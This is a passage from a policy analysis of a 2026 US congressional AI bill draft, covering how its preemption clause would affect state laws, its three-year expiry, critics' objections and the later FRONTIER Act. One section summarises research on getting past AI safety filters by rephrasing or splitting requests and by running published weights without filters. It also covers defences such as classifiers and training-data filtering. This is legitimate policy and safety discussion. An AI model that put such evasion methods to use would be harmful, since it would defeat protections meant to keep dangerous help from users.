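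The main consumer protections in SB 189 bind deployers, such as employers and landlords. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a deployer to notify people that it uses a tool covered by the bill. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The person can also correct wrong information and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. These rules concern the use of a finished product, so section 121 clearly preserves them.

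Developers mainly have to give deployers documents covering the tool's intended uses, its known harmful uses and limitations, and how to monitor it. They must also give notice of important updates. This is the kind of information found in a product manual, so the requirement would probably survive preemption as a rule on "offering" a product.

Colorado also requires a developer to describe "the categories of data" it used to train the tool, as far as it knows them, and this requirement is harder to classify. It resembles AB 2013, so a company that had trained its own scoring model would cite any ruling against the California law. Colorado would have a somewhat better defense than California, because the description goes to a business customer that needs to understand the tool, and the duty applies only to tools that the developer offered for such decisions. A court might still strike down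 the requirement for companies that train models but leave it in force for those that build tools from someone else's models.

Colorado's SB 189 also leaves out many of the companies that section 121 is meant to protect, and a laboratory that trains a general-purpose language model would often have no duties under it. A company that makes a component is not a developer if it doesn't know that someone has built the component into a decision tool. General-purpose chatbots are exempt if nobody markets or configures them for these decisions and their terms of use forbid that use.

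Bullock's prediction that the clause would almost certainly displace SB 189 is therefore wrong for nearly all of the law. SB 189 also does not fit ARI's argument that protections for workers "inevitably reach the development layer", because it does not order anyone to retrain a model. Colorado's 2024 act was more exposed to preemption because it imposed a duty of care against discrimination on developers. But the state legislature repealed that duty, and the governor signed the repeal three weeks before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft.

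### California's rules on automated decisions

California's regulations under its consumer privacy act cover similar decisions. Businesses that use automated technology for decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care face requirements on notice, opt-outs and risk assessment, according to the law firm Metaverse Law. The notice and opt-out requirements apply when a business uses a tool on people, so they would survive preemption for the same reason as Colorado's rules for deployers.

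Section 7153 is the provision most exposed to preemption. Out of Control describes it as addressing businesses that process personal information to train automated decision-making technology. The section belongs to a general privacy act, but if a court judged it separately, the court would probably find it preempted to the extent that it governs model training.

The preemption could let California require risk assessments from a bank that buys a tool to score loan applicants but not from a bank that trains its own model. The first bank assesses its use of a model that the maker has already deployed, so California can require the assessment. The second bank must assess its model before first using it. Because evaluation before deployment counts as development, that bank could argue that California has no power to require the assessment. The state would then have less control over the bank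 that made more of the important choices itself.

California could reduce the risk by tying the assessment to the decision to use a tool on applicants, regardless of who trained it. A judge might still ask whether the assessment covered the bank's planned use of the model, such as how often loan officers may override the score, or the model's development, such as which past loans went into the training data.

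### Idaho's chatbot law

Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act is one of many recent state laws on chatbots and children. It applies to operators, meaning, as Out of Control describes them, those who offer the public a conversational AI service. Operators must make certain disclosures, have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, take measures to protect minors, and provide account and privacy tools.

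Bullock cites the Idaho law as an example of a chatbot law that section 121 might or might not displace. Out of Control responds that nothing in the Idaho law requires a change to a model, and quotes a provision that the law "shall not create liability for the developer of an AI model" when another company's chatbot breaks the rules.

That provision is strong evidence against preemption. The Idaho legislature distinguished between models and the services built on them, much as the draft does, and applied the law's duties to the services. The provision does not settle every case, because a large AI company that runs a chatbot on its own model would be liable as the operator. But such a company can meet these duties without retraining the model, so the law would very probably escape preemption even for companies that train their own models.

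Other chatbot laws may be more likely to be preempted. The Future of Privacy Forum expects courts to preserve laws about how companies offer chatbots more readily than laws that require changes to how companies train, test or design a model before release. For example, a state law requiring companies to remove all sexual material from a chatbot's training data would probably be preempted.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would not override California's laws on chatbots and deepfake pornography. That is probably right, but the article also reported that the draft would not override SB 315, the Illinois frontier law, which Trahan's office says the draft would federalize.

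### Deepfake laws

ARI argues that companies can comply with self-harm rules only by training models differently, and it makes the same argument about laws against intimate deepfakes and voice cloning. But a law can punish the person who makes or spreads a fake without requiring anything of the model's developer. Most state laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual sexual images work this way.

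California's AB 602, from 2019, for example, gives people a right to sue over sexual deepfakes, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Such a lawsuit concerns an image and what someone did with it, so section 121 would not preempt it. Courts can also block deepfake laws. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked AB 2839, California's law on deceptive election content, because it probably violated the First Amendment.

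The clause would matter more if a state regulated the tools, such as the growing number of apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. A state could ban companies from offering such an app, because that would regulate distribution, but it could not stop them from training a model for the purpose. It would have to wait until someone released the app or used it. For an app that anyone can download, waiting until release may do little harm. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, thousands of people may copy them before the attorney general gets to court.

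### Likely outcomes

The table gives the most likely result if a state defended its law to a final ruling. Some states might instead agree to a pause, as Colorado did with its 2024 act. A preemption claim under section 121 would give companies another ground for seeking such an agreement.

| Law | Part most at risk | Likely fate |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 (training data) | Summaries of the data used to train models | Mostly falls; duties on companies that only build systems may survive |
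| California SB 942 (watermarks) | Any duty to build the watermark into a model | Mostly survives, though Trahan's office expects part of it to fall |
| California AB 1008 (personal information) | Demands that a company could meet only by retraining | Very probably survives |
| Texas TRAIGA (harmful systems) | The word "develop", as applied to training a model | Mostly survives |
| Colorado SB 189 (automated decisions) | Descriptions of training data, from companies that train models | Almost all survives |
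| California automated-decision rules | Section 7153; assessments of a business's own models before use | Partly falls; notices and opt-outs survive |
| Idaho Conversational AI Safety Act | Any duty that an operator could meet only by retraining | Very probably survives |
| California AB 602 (sexual deepfakes) | None | Survives |

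## The three-year limit and what happens when it ends

Under Obernolte and Trahan's draft, section 121 "shall cease to have effect 3 years after the date of enactment" unless Congress reauthorizes it first. Enactment is normally the day the president signs a bill, so the three years would start that day.

Congress would have to pass another statute to extend the ban. Both chambers would have to approve the same text, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, and then the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto. Neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department could extend the ban alone. If the ban expired, Congress could still pass it again a month later and even backdate it, as it once did with a ban on internet taxes.

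### What else would expire

Sections 111 and 112, which contain the federal framework, reporting and audit duties, have the same three-year limit. So does the section that establishes CAISI by statute, although the Commerce Department already runs CAISI without a statute and could presumably continue to do so. If Congress did nothing, states would regain their power over model development on the day the federal duties ended.

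The draft gives each of these sections its own expiry clause, and none depends on another. Congress could renew section 121 alone, which would leave a ban on state rules without any federal safety duties, much like the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025. It could also renew only sections 111 and 112, which would let states add to the federal rules. The sponsors could make the first outcome less likely by making the ban last only as long as the federal duties do.

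Section 113, on whistleblowers, has no expiry date, but it covers only reports of federal violations, and there would be far fewer violations to report after sections 111 and 112 expired.

Section 112 requires developers and auditors to keep audit records for five years, but the section itself lasts only three. Its Freedom of Information Act exemption for audit reports would end as well. If a journalist then requested the reports, the government would have to rely on that act's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information to withhold them.

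Section 112 also contains the auditors' immunity from lawsuits. Suppose an auditor approved a company's safeguards in 2029 and the company's model caused a disaster in 2031. The victims would argue that the immunity had expired, and the auditor would argue that it still covered work done while the section was in force. Insurers would probably want this question settled before they covered any auditor.

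Federal fines are more likely to survive the law's expiry. Under a general federal statute, penalties already incurred under a temporary law remain enforceable after it expires, unless that law expressly provides otherwise. The US attorney general could therefore still sue in 2030 over a violation from 2029, and state attorneys general who had opted in probably could too.

### A timeline from 1 January 2027

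New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both frontier AI laws, take effect on 1 January 2027. If the draft became law that same day, it would preempt them before either state could enforce its law.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The ban on state development rules begins |
| 2 March 2027 | Deadline for establishing CAISI under the new law; its director must follow within three months |
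| 30 June 2027 | Deadline for CAISI to open its incident reporting system |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for federal frameworks; first audit date; CAISI's first report to Congress |
| 1 July 2028 | Second audit date |
| 1 January 2029 | Third audit date; CAISI's second report to Congress |
| 1 July 2029 | Fourth audit date |
| 30 September 2029 | End of the last fiscal year for which the draft authorizes CAISI funding |
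| 1 January 2030 | The ban, the federal duties and CAISI's statutory basis expire |

Four audit dates fall before the expiry. A fifth would fall on the expiry day itself, when the duty would no longer exist.

Fewer than four audits may be finished in time. Section 112 sets a deadline for a company to retain an auditor, but none for the auditor to finish. If each audit took six months, only three would be complete before the final day. CAISI would also have to write licensing rules and approve some auditors before any company could hire one, and its director might not start until June 2027. CAISI could order extra audits, for instance after a serious incident, but a company that received a bad report in the summer of 2029 might decide to wait for the law to expire.

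Congress would have little evidence when it decided whether to renew the law. CAISI would have to report to Congress every year on incidents, audits and gaps in its legal powers. The first report would be due on the first audit date, too early to contain much about audits, and the third would come too late, on the day the law expired. The second, in January 2029, would probably be the only one to provide useful audit results in time. A Congress elected in November 2028 and a new president would then decide on renewal.

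### Whether state laws would revive by themselves

Section 121 has no provision on what happens to a displaced state law when the ban ends. The closest precedents are in bankruptcy law. The national bankruptcy act of 1867 suspended conflicting state insolvency laws until its repeal took effect in 1878.

*Tua v. Carriere*, an 1886 U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a failed New Orleans firm that had surrendered its property to a state court for the benefit of all its creditors. One creditor tried to seize the property for himself, arguing that Louisiana's insolvency law was void because the state had passed it while a federal bankruptcy act was in force. The Court found that the law dated from 1817 and had revived when Congress repealed the federal act. In 1892 the Court likewise held that Massachusetts did not have to re-enact its insolvency law after the repeal.

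SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would therefore very probably come back into force on 1 January 2030 without another vote. If a court had blocked one of them because of section 121, the state would first have to ask the court to lift its order.

Laws that states pass during the three years are a harder case. In the Louisiana decision, the Court added that a state law passed while the federal act was in force would have been dormant until the repeal. That helps the states, but the Court did not need to decide the point, and the 1867 act displaced state laws only where they conflicted with it. Section 121 expressly forbids states to "establish" development laws, so a company could argue that a law passed in breach of that ban was void from the start.

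A state could reply that Congress can suspend a state's power but cannot destroy it. *In re Damon*, an 1879 decision from Maine, quotes Chief Justice John Marshall's view that repealing a federal bankruptcy law "removes a disability" on the states. But this reasoning also helps the company, because a law may be invalid if the legislature was under a disability when it voted.

A cautious state would pass the law again after the ban expired. Many legislatures could do so within weeks, but Texas holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so it might have to wait until 2031. The sponsors could avoid the problem by adding one sentence that allows states to pass laws during the ban, provided the laws take effect after it ends. Companies would still be free of state development rules while the ban lasted.

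### Violations during the three years

Even if SB 53 revived, California might not be able to fine a company in 2030 for breaking its safety framework in 2028. *In re Damon* gives the state some support, because it quotes an earlier Massachusetts ruling that the revived insolvency law's limits on debt relief applied "although the acts occurred during its suspension". But refusing to cancel a debt is different from imposing a fine. Section 121 would also bar California from keeping SB 53 "in effect", so the company could argue, probably successfully, that state law did not require it to follow its framework in 2028. California could still act if the violation continued after the ban ended, for example if the company had no framework in force in January 2030.

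A violation from before the ban is different, because the state duty did exist then. If a company broke SB 53 in 2026, California would have to stop pursuing the violation on 1 January 2027 and could resume three years later. By then the state's deadline for suing might have passed, and section 121 does not pause such deadlines.

### Two views of the limit

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan presents the expiry date as a way to force Congress "to remain engaged" and to take account of new court rulings and changes in the technology. The joint expiry adds to the pressure by giving both AI companies and safety advocates a reason to negotiate. If Congress let everything lapse, the companies would lose their protection from state rules, and the advocates would lose the federal audits.

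Bullock is more worried about the stronger laws that states could not pass from 2027 to 2029. In Bullock's view, the existing frontier laws were only a foundation, and state laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones. Congress might therefore never pass stronger rules, and a framework designed for the AI of 2026 could stay in place indefinitely.

AI policy can change a lot in three years. On 12 June 2026, about two months after the Mythos announcement, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The administration had spent months trying to displace state safety laws, and it was now running what Bullock calls "a de facto licensing regime". The episode shows that the federal government can act quickly when it is alarmed, though Bullock considers the legal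 basis questionable and the process haphazard.

The word "indefinitely" seems too strong for a law with an expiry date. Congress could amend the framework at any time, and the Commerce Department could tighten parts of it by regulation before the three years end. But Congress could also renew the whole package unchanged because that would be easier than renegotiating it. Congress would have little state experience to learn from in designing something better, since Illinois, for example, would never have tried its published audits.

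### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

Congress has renewed a temporary ban on state action this way before. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998 was also supposed to last three years. It barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access and multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce (Maguire and Noto, *Internet Taxation*, 2005).

The ban expired on 21 October 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007), and the president signed an extension five weeks later. It expired again in November 2003. The Tax Adviser (2015) reports that the next extension, signed in December 2004, applied retroactively to November 2003. If Congress extended section 121 retroactively, a state that had begun enforcing its development laws during a gap could turn out to have lacked the power to do so.

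According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, Congress extended the original three-year tax ban eight times before making it permanent in February 2016, more than seventeen years after it began.

The expiry dates sometimes made Congress reconsider. In September 2003 the House voted to make the ban permanent. Mark (2003), in *Think Tank*, reported that a Washington research group wanted to keep it temporary, partly because nobody knew how much revenue the states would lose. In 2004 Congress extended the ban temporarily again and made substantive changes to it. By 2015 renewal had become routine. The Congressional Research Service lists three extensions that year, one for only 11 days and the other two inside spending bills. The ban became permanent through a trade bill that the Senate passed 75 to 20, according to The Tax Adviser (2016).

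Supporters of AI preemption often cite this law, but the Center for American Progress points out that it dealt with one well-defined activity, taxation. It also let states keep their existing access taxes until June 2020, whereas section 121 would suspend existing laws from the first day. States would therefore have more reason to oppose renewing section 121. Internet users had an interest in keeping the tax ban, while a ban on state AI rules would face organized opposition.

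But those opponents would face a hard choice if blocking the renewal also meant losing the federal audits. Congress therefore seems at least as likely to extend the whole package with few changes as to take the fresh look that Trahan's office wants, which gives Bullock's worry some force.

The sponsors could reduce that risk by letting only the ban expire. *Be It Enacted*, Dean Ball's earlier proposal in Hyperdimensional, takes this approach. Its bar on certain state AI laws, such as those on algorithmic pricing and discrimination, would end after three years, while its federal duties would be permanent. If the draft did the same, safety advocates could oppose a renewal without risking the audits, and companies that wanted the ban extended would have to offer something new in return.

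## Why critics said the clause freezes state consumer protections

Most of the organized opposition to section 121 formed within two weeks of the draft's release, and many critics used the word "freeze." J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned in the group's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) that the bill "would effectively freeze the most active source of AI accountability" in the country. Two days later, Tech Times made the same charge in the headline of *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The article itself describes a narrower ban, on state laws about how companies build AI, and reports that states could still enforce civil rights, labor and consumer privacy law.

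### Who objected

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call. On 16 June, ARI (2026) published an open letter in which state lawmakers told Congress that the draft would "freeze a sweeping set of state laws". The Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) counts 203 signers from 42 states. Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort with Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. The signers are a small fraction of the roughly 7,400 US state legislators, but they come from both parties and include Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

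Two days later, more than 130 civil society groups and unions wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), they accept that the draft has "some worthwhile provisions" but call the ban on state regulation "the heart of this proposal". The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union responded "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. Some of Trahan's constituents also objected. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports a letter from Massachusetts groups including Common Cause and the Disability Law Center. Republican Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

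Not all of these critics oppose a federal law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and supported its audits, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In August the alliance's senior policy manager argued in Fortune (2026) that Congress should pass a federal framework.

The House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy objected on different grounds. Its co-chairs, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, wrote in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". They did not mention preemption, so their statement is weak evidence for the charge that the clause freezes state consumer protections, although news reports often listed it with the other criticisms.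 Lieu later complained that "there's a lot of issues it does not cover", according to Legis1, though his office has also posted an article in which he praised the two sponsors for producing a draft.

### Whether only training can fix the harm

ARI argues that a company can fix a biased or dangerous model only during development. If that is right, a state that can regulate only deployment cannot fix a hiring tool that discriminates, a chatbot that encourages self-harm or a program that copies a singer's voice. The groups that signed Demand Progress's letter likewise call training the "only way" to stop a model from doing something dangerous. They add that AI companies' own safety frameworks treat filters as "a thin last line of defense".

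Their first example, a chatbot that explains how to build a biological weapon, is a poor one. Since May 2025 Anthropic has relied heavily on filters against this danger. The filters are separate models that read users' questions and the chatbot's answers and block the dangerous ones, without changing the chatbot's weights. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested an early version on 10,000 prompts designed to trick the chatbot into giving forbidden help. The share that succeeded fell from 86 percent to about 4 percent.

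Determined people can still get past filters. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had bypassed the safeguards of every system they had examined, though some newer systems took hours of expert work where older ones had taken minutes. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 also found that attacks had become harder, but that users could still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its models' safety training could become less reliable over a long conversation, when a distressed teenager may most need it. A careful company would use both filters and training, and would probably want a person to review the worst cases.

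Out of Control lists steps a company could take without changing a model, but it doesn't measure how well any of them work. System instructions are among the weaker options, since a persistent user can often get a model to stop following them, and a child can get around an age setting by borrowing a parent's account.

The critics have a stronger case when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of small language models. The resulting models were much more resistant to later training on that material than models whose safeguards were added after training. Section 121 would stop a state from requiring developers to remove such text from training data. The state could still act against someone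 who distributed a dangerous model, but by then other people might have copies.

Bias is also hard to fix afterwards. A filter can recognize a sentence that encourages suicide, but a single rejected job application usually looks normal, and the pattern appears only across many applicants. The groups' letter cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted future medical costs, and because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it rated Black patients as less in need of help. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict illness as well as cost, most of the bias disappeared. Section 121 counts choosing the training objective as development, so a state could not have ordered that change.

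Human review may not help much in such cases. In a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, people received an AI system's advice on which job applicants to choose, and they mostly followed it when the system favored one race. Employers also cannot add points to a disadvantaged group's scores, because federal law has banned adjusting employment test scores by race since 1991.

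But a state could prompt a repair without ordering one. For example, it could forbid hospitals to use any tool that gives equally sick patients different priority by race, and hospitals would then demand a better version or buy from someone else. ARI considers only a complete ban on AI in employment decisions, which it calls "a blunt, unlikely intervention". A ban on only those tools that fail a bias test would be much less blunt. It would escape preemption under a facial test, but under a functional test the manufacturer could argue that only retraining the tool would satisfy the ban.

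The argument about copied voices is weaker. ARI says a developer must either train a model not to imitate an artist or remove the artist from the training data. But many voice-cloning programs can copy a singer's voice from a short recording that the user supplies, even if the singer was never in the training data. A state could make the company that offers the program check for consent, or punish the person who releases the fake song, without requiring anyone to retrain a model.

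A filter trained on examples is an AI model under section 121 of the draft, so a state could not dictate how anyone trained it. The state could probably still require a chatbot company to use a filter, since the company can buy one that is already on the market.

### Who holds the evidence

The hospital study also weakens ARI's claim that only developers hold the evidence of unequal treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the software's scores with a hospital's own records of how sick its patients were. They could detect the bias without knowing what the software predicted, although they needed to know that to explain it.

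Outsiders can also test a finished product. A researcher can send a hiring tool hundreds of pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the scores. Section 121 would let a state require vendors to permit such tests once a tool was on sale. A tool that a large employer had built for itself would be harder to test, because outsiders would have no access unless a state required it.

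In chatbot cases, much of the evidence is in the conversations, and a family may already have a copy on a child's phone. Demand Progress's letter cites a January 2026 news report that Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and other mental health harms. The families reached that agreement without a state law on how companies train models. It shows that such families can put pressure on a company, though it doesn't establish what a jury would have decided.

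State attorneys general could obtain the federal audit reports, but these would do little to replace the development records that states could no longer require. The audits cover catastrophic risk, so they would rarely help a rejected tenant or the parent of a teenager.

### What the draft takes away and what it puts in place

Steinhauser's test, that a federal standard should protect at least as much as it preempts, is useful for comparing what the draft removes with what it offers instead. Section 121 would preempt state rules on AI development on every subject and for models of every size. Apart from existing general law, the protections that would replace them are much narrower.

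| Subject of a state development rule | What the draft would put in its place |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Binding duties on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits |
| Summaries of training data | No binding duty; a pilot program for a voluntary template |
| Watermarks built into a model | Voluntary guidelines |
| Racial or sex bias introduced in training | No new duty |
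| Sexual or self-harm material in a chatbot's training data | No new duty |
| Artists' voices in training data | No new duty |
| Smaller models with dangerous specialties | No new duty |

The state lawmakers therefore overstated their case when they wrote, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the draft would override state laws without a federal framework "to replace current state protections". The draft includes such a framework for frontier safety, and parts of it are stricter than the state laws. The lawmakers' complaint is accurate for most of the other rows. Branch's warning that the draft would defer to federal oversight that does not yet exist is also partly right, because federal agencies have yet to write many of the rules under sections 111 and 112.

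Public Citizen also says the bill does not address harms including housing and employment discrimination, consumer fraud, AI companions and deepfakes. But the draft does address fraud. According to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, it would double the maximum fines for several kinds of federal fraud to $2 million and increase penalties when the offender uses AI. The draft would also address some effects on workers by requiring employers that must give notice of a mass layoff to disclose when AI was a substantial factor and estimate the share of the job losses it caused.

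Consumers lose protection from the lack of a federal rule only where the draft also removes a state rule. States could keep their laws on AI companions, landlords' use of screening tools and people who spread deepfakes. The American Action Forum describes the draft as "largely preserving state authority over AI deployment and consumer applications". Most items on Public Citizen's list are reasons to want a broader federal bill rather than examples of protections this one takes away.

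Civil rights groups make a stronger version of the objection. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* quotes Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights as saying, "Leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable." The draft would stop states from requiring developers to check training data for racial bias, and would not impose a federal duty to do so. Few existing state laws go that far, especially since Colorado repealed its duty of care, so the draft would mostly block laws that states might otherwise have passed by 2030.

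Bullock makes a political argument from the same gap. Parents' groups and other supporters of child safety laws have a lot of influence, and the draft would put those laws at risk in return for "great frontier AI safety provisions but no child safety provisions". Even if courts eventually upheld nearly every chatbot law, these groups would gain nothing from the deal. Adding a federal rule for children's chatbots could give them a reason to support the bill, but negotiating one would probably delay it.

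ARI and the Demand Progress letter both object that the draft does not require any company to make its products safe. It requires large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but it sets no minimum level of safety for every model. The same is true of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which these critics want to keep. The objection works better as an argument about what states should get in return for preemption. If they must give up the power to pass stronger laws, they can reasonably ask Congress for more than a somewhat improved version of what they already have.

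### A floor turned into a ceiling

Sacha Haworth, director of the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, said in the group's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) that the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and trades away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". The first claim is accurate for model development, but the second is wrong about the frontier duties and much too broad about consumer laws.

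The draft does not limit how strictly states can regulate the use of AI. In the sponsors' announcement, published by the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, Houchin said the bill preserves "the ability of states and parents to protect children". California could require stricter age checks on chatbots than Texas does, and both could change their rules every year.

In its frequently asked questions, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan likens the draft's shared enforcement to that of the Clean Air Act and the federal law on children's online privacy. The Clean Air Act is an awkward comparison for a bill that limits how strict state laws can be, because the act generally lets states set stricter limits on factories and power plants. It bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California can ask the federal government for permission to set stricter ones,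 and other states can then copy them.

Section 121 resembles the rule for cars, because companies design both cars and AI models once and sell them everywhere, but it has no exception for California. Obernolte and Trahan could add one. Companies would then face at most two sets of development rules, and Congress could see how a stricter set worked. The industry would object that the stricter set would become the national one in practice, since few companies would train a separate model for California.

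Demand Progress and its co-signers ask Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it". A union-backed letter from before the draft, posted by the Economic Policy Institute, likewise asks for "a floor, not a ceiling" and warns that fixed federal protections would soon become obsolete. The main weakness of this proposal is that a floor would not resolve conflicts between state laws, for example if one state required developers to delete certain training data and another required them to keep it for inspection. The groups answer that the patchwork "has not materialized", which is largely true of frontier safety laws so far.

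In an op-ed excerpted in her office's *Why Congress Must Lead on AI Standards*, Trahan wrote that each day without a comprehensive federal standard "puts every American at greater risk". A federal floor would end that delay as quickly as a ceiling, though Obernolte and other Republicans might not vote for a bill without a ceiling.

### The cost of going to court

Some critics worry more about how long court cases would take than about how judges would rule. "Preemption does not have to win in court to win," the groups wrote in the letter from Demand Progress. They expect companies to argue that almost any AI law regulates development, and they expect a state attorney general with a small budget to give up before trial.

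As evidence that this is already happening, they cite AB 1064, a California bill that would have restricted chatbots that pose certain risks to children. Opponents said it would force companies to "modify how their underlying models are trained and evaluated". The letter attributes the tactic to industry, but its footnote cites a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, though a company's lawyers could easily borrow the argument.

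When xAI sued, Colorado paused its 2024 act, while California fought the suit and has so far kept its training-data law in force. A large state can afford to fight such suits more easily than a small one. A claim under section 121 would be strong against laws that mention training.

The claim would be very weak against other laws. The groups list rules in Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky that allow a self-driving vehicle to operate only if it can obey traffic laws and stop safely after a failure. Those rules set conditions for using a vehicle on the road, and section 121 expressly leaves such conditions to the states, so a court would very probably uphold them. A weak lawsuit still costs money, but a state can usually keep enforcing its law until a judge orders it to stop.

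### How accurate "freeze" is

Section 121 would suspend existing state laws on model development as well as block new ones, so "freeze" is too mild a word, since freezing a law ordinarily means keeping it as it is. Tech Times describes the clause as a bar on "new" laws, which leaves out the suspension of existing ones.

States could keep enforcing most consumer protections and writing new ones, so "freezes" is mostly the wrong word for the clause's effect on consumer protections in general. Consumers would lose the protections that depend on regulating how companies train models, such as California's training-data summaries, and any stronger rules of that kind that states might have added. Axios was more accurate than most headlines when it reported that the draft "would freeze state AI development regulation for three years".

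### The surveys in the sponsors' districts

On the day the sponsors released the draft, the Tech Oversight Project published two surveys it had commissioned from Public Policy Polling. It said that 56 percent of Obernolte's surveyed constituents and 63 percent of Trahan's opposed their representative's efforts to weaken laws on catastrophic risk. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* repeated both figures but did not include the wording of the questions.

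The pollsters questioned 866 people in Obernolte's California district on 14 and 15 May (margin of error 3.3 percentage points) and 637 in Trahan's Massachusetts district on 19 and 20 May (3.9 points). Both surveys took place before the draft was public, so respondents could not have judged its text.

The wording of the California survey favored its sponsor's side. According to Public Policy Polling's *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026), interviewers told people that Obernolte's legislation would "weaken or water down" laws protecting them from "massive loss to human life", biological weapons and chemical weapons. They then asked whether Congress should weaken those laws or keep them. Fifty-six percent chose to keep them, 16 percent to weaken them, and 29 percent were unsure. The question did not mention that federal safety duties might replace the state ones.

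A second question told respondents that the legislation would weaken California's protections for children against chatbots, and 58 percent said Congress should not do that. The draft released three weeks later does not affect most such protections. The answers show support for AI safety laws in a district where 51 percent of the sample approved of Trump, but they do not show what people there think of section 121.

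A later poll, sponsored by Anthropic, used a more neutral question. Between 23 June and 1 July, MassINC Polling Group told 1,264 registered Massachusetts voters that states including New York and California require the largest AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Seventy-nine percent supported similar requirements in Massachusetts, and 12 percent opposed them. Sixty-six percent wanted the state to act before the federal government did (MassINC Polling Group, *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models*, 2026). A voter could hold that view and still accept a single national standard once Congress had passed one.

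## The narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks after releasing the June draft, the same six members introduced a smaller bill with a different preemption clause. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is 74 pages long and keeps only the draft's rules on frontier AI. Its section 9 would take much less power from states than section 121 of the draft would, but the loss might be permanent.

### Too broad for some, too narrow for others

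Many Democrats objected that the June clause took too much power from the states, while many Republicans objected that it took too little because it left the deployment and use of AI to state law. The Washington Examiner listed industry groups among the draft's opponents, along with civil society and labor.

The complaint that the clause was too narrow has some merit. Most state AI laws concern what people do with AI, so a clause limited to development leaves most of them in place. A firm that sells a tenant-screening tool built on another company's model would have gained almost nothing from section 121, because it would still have had to follow Colorado's rules in Colorado and different rules elsewhere. The moratorium that the House passed in 2025 would have freed it from most of those rules.

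But a wider clause would require Congress either to replace the state laws with federal standards for hiring, lending, housing and children's chatbots, or to revive the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025. A bill also needed votes from both parties, and Trahan had ruled out a bare moratorium. Narrowing the clause was therefore the easier way to win votes, at least among Democrats.

### One-to-one preemption

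Bullock had proposed a narrower approach called one-to-one preemption, in which states lose authority over a subject only if federal rules cover it. Congress would replace state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks with robust federal rules. Bullock called this "a very reasonable compromise".

For example, a state could no longer require a frontier developer to report the theft of a model's weights, because federal law would require that report. It could still regulate the data that companies use to train hiring models, because no federal rule would cover that. Under this approach, a federal rule would exist wherever a state rule is preempted, but it may be less strict, and Congress may not update it when the technology changes.

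The sponsors adopted much of this idea. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says section 9 matches preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies". In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Peters says researchers, experts and civil society groups helped improve the June text.

### What section 9 covers

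According to the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), states may not "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, such as their safety frameworks and test results;
- outside audits of how developers manage those risks, including any requirement to obtain approval before releasing a model;
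- developers' reports to government about safety and security incidents.

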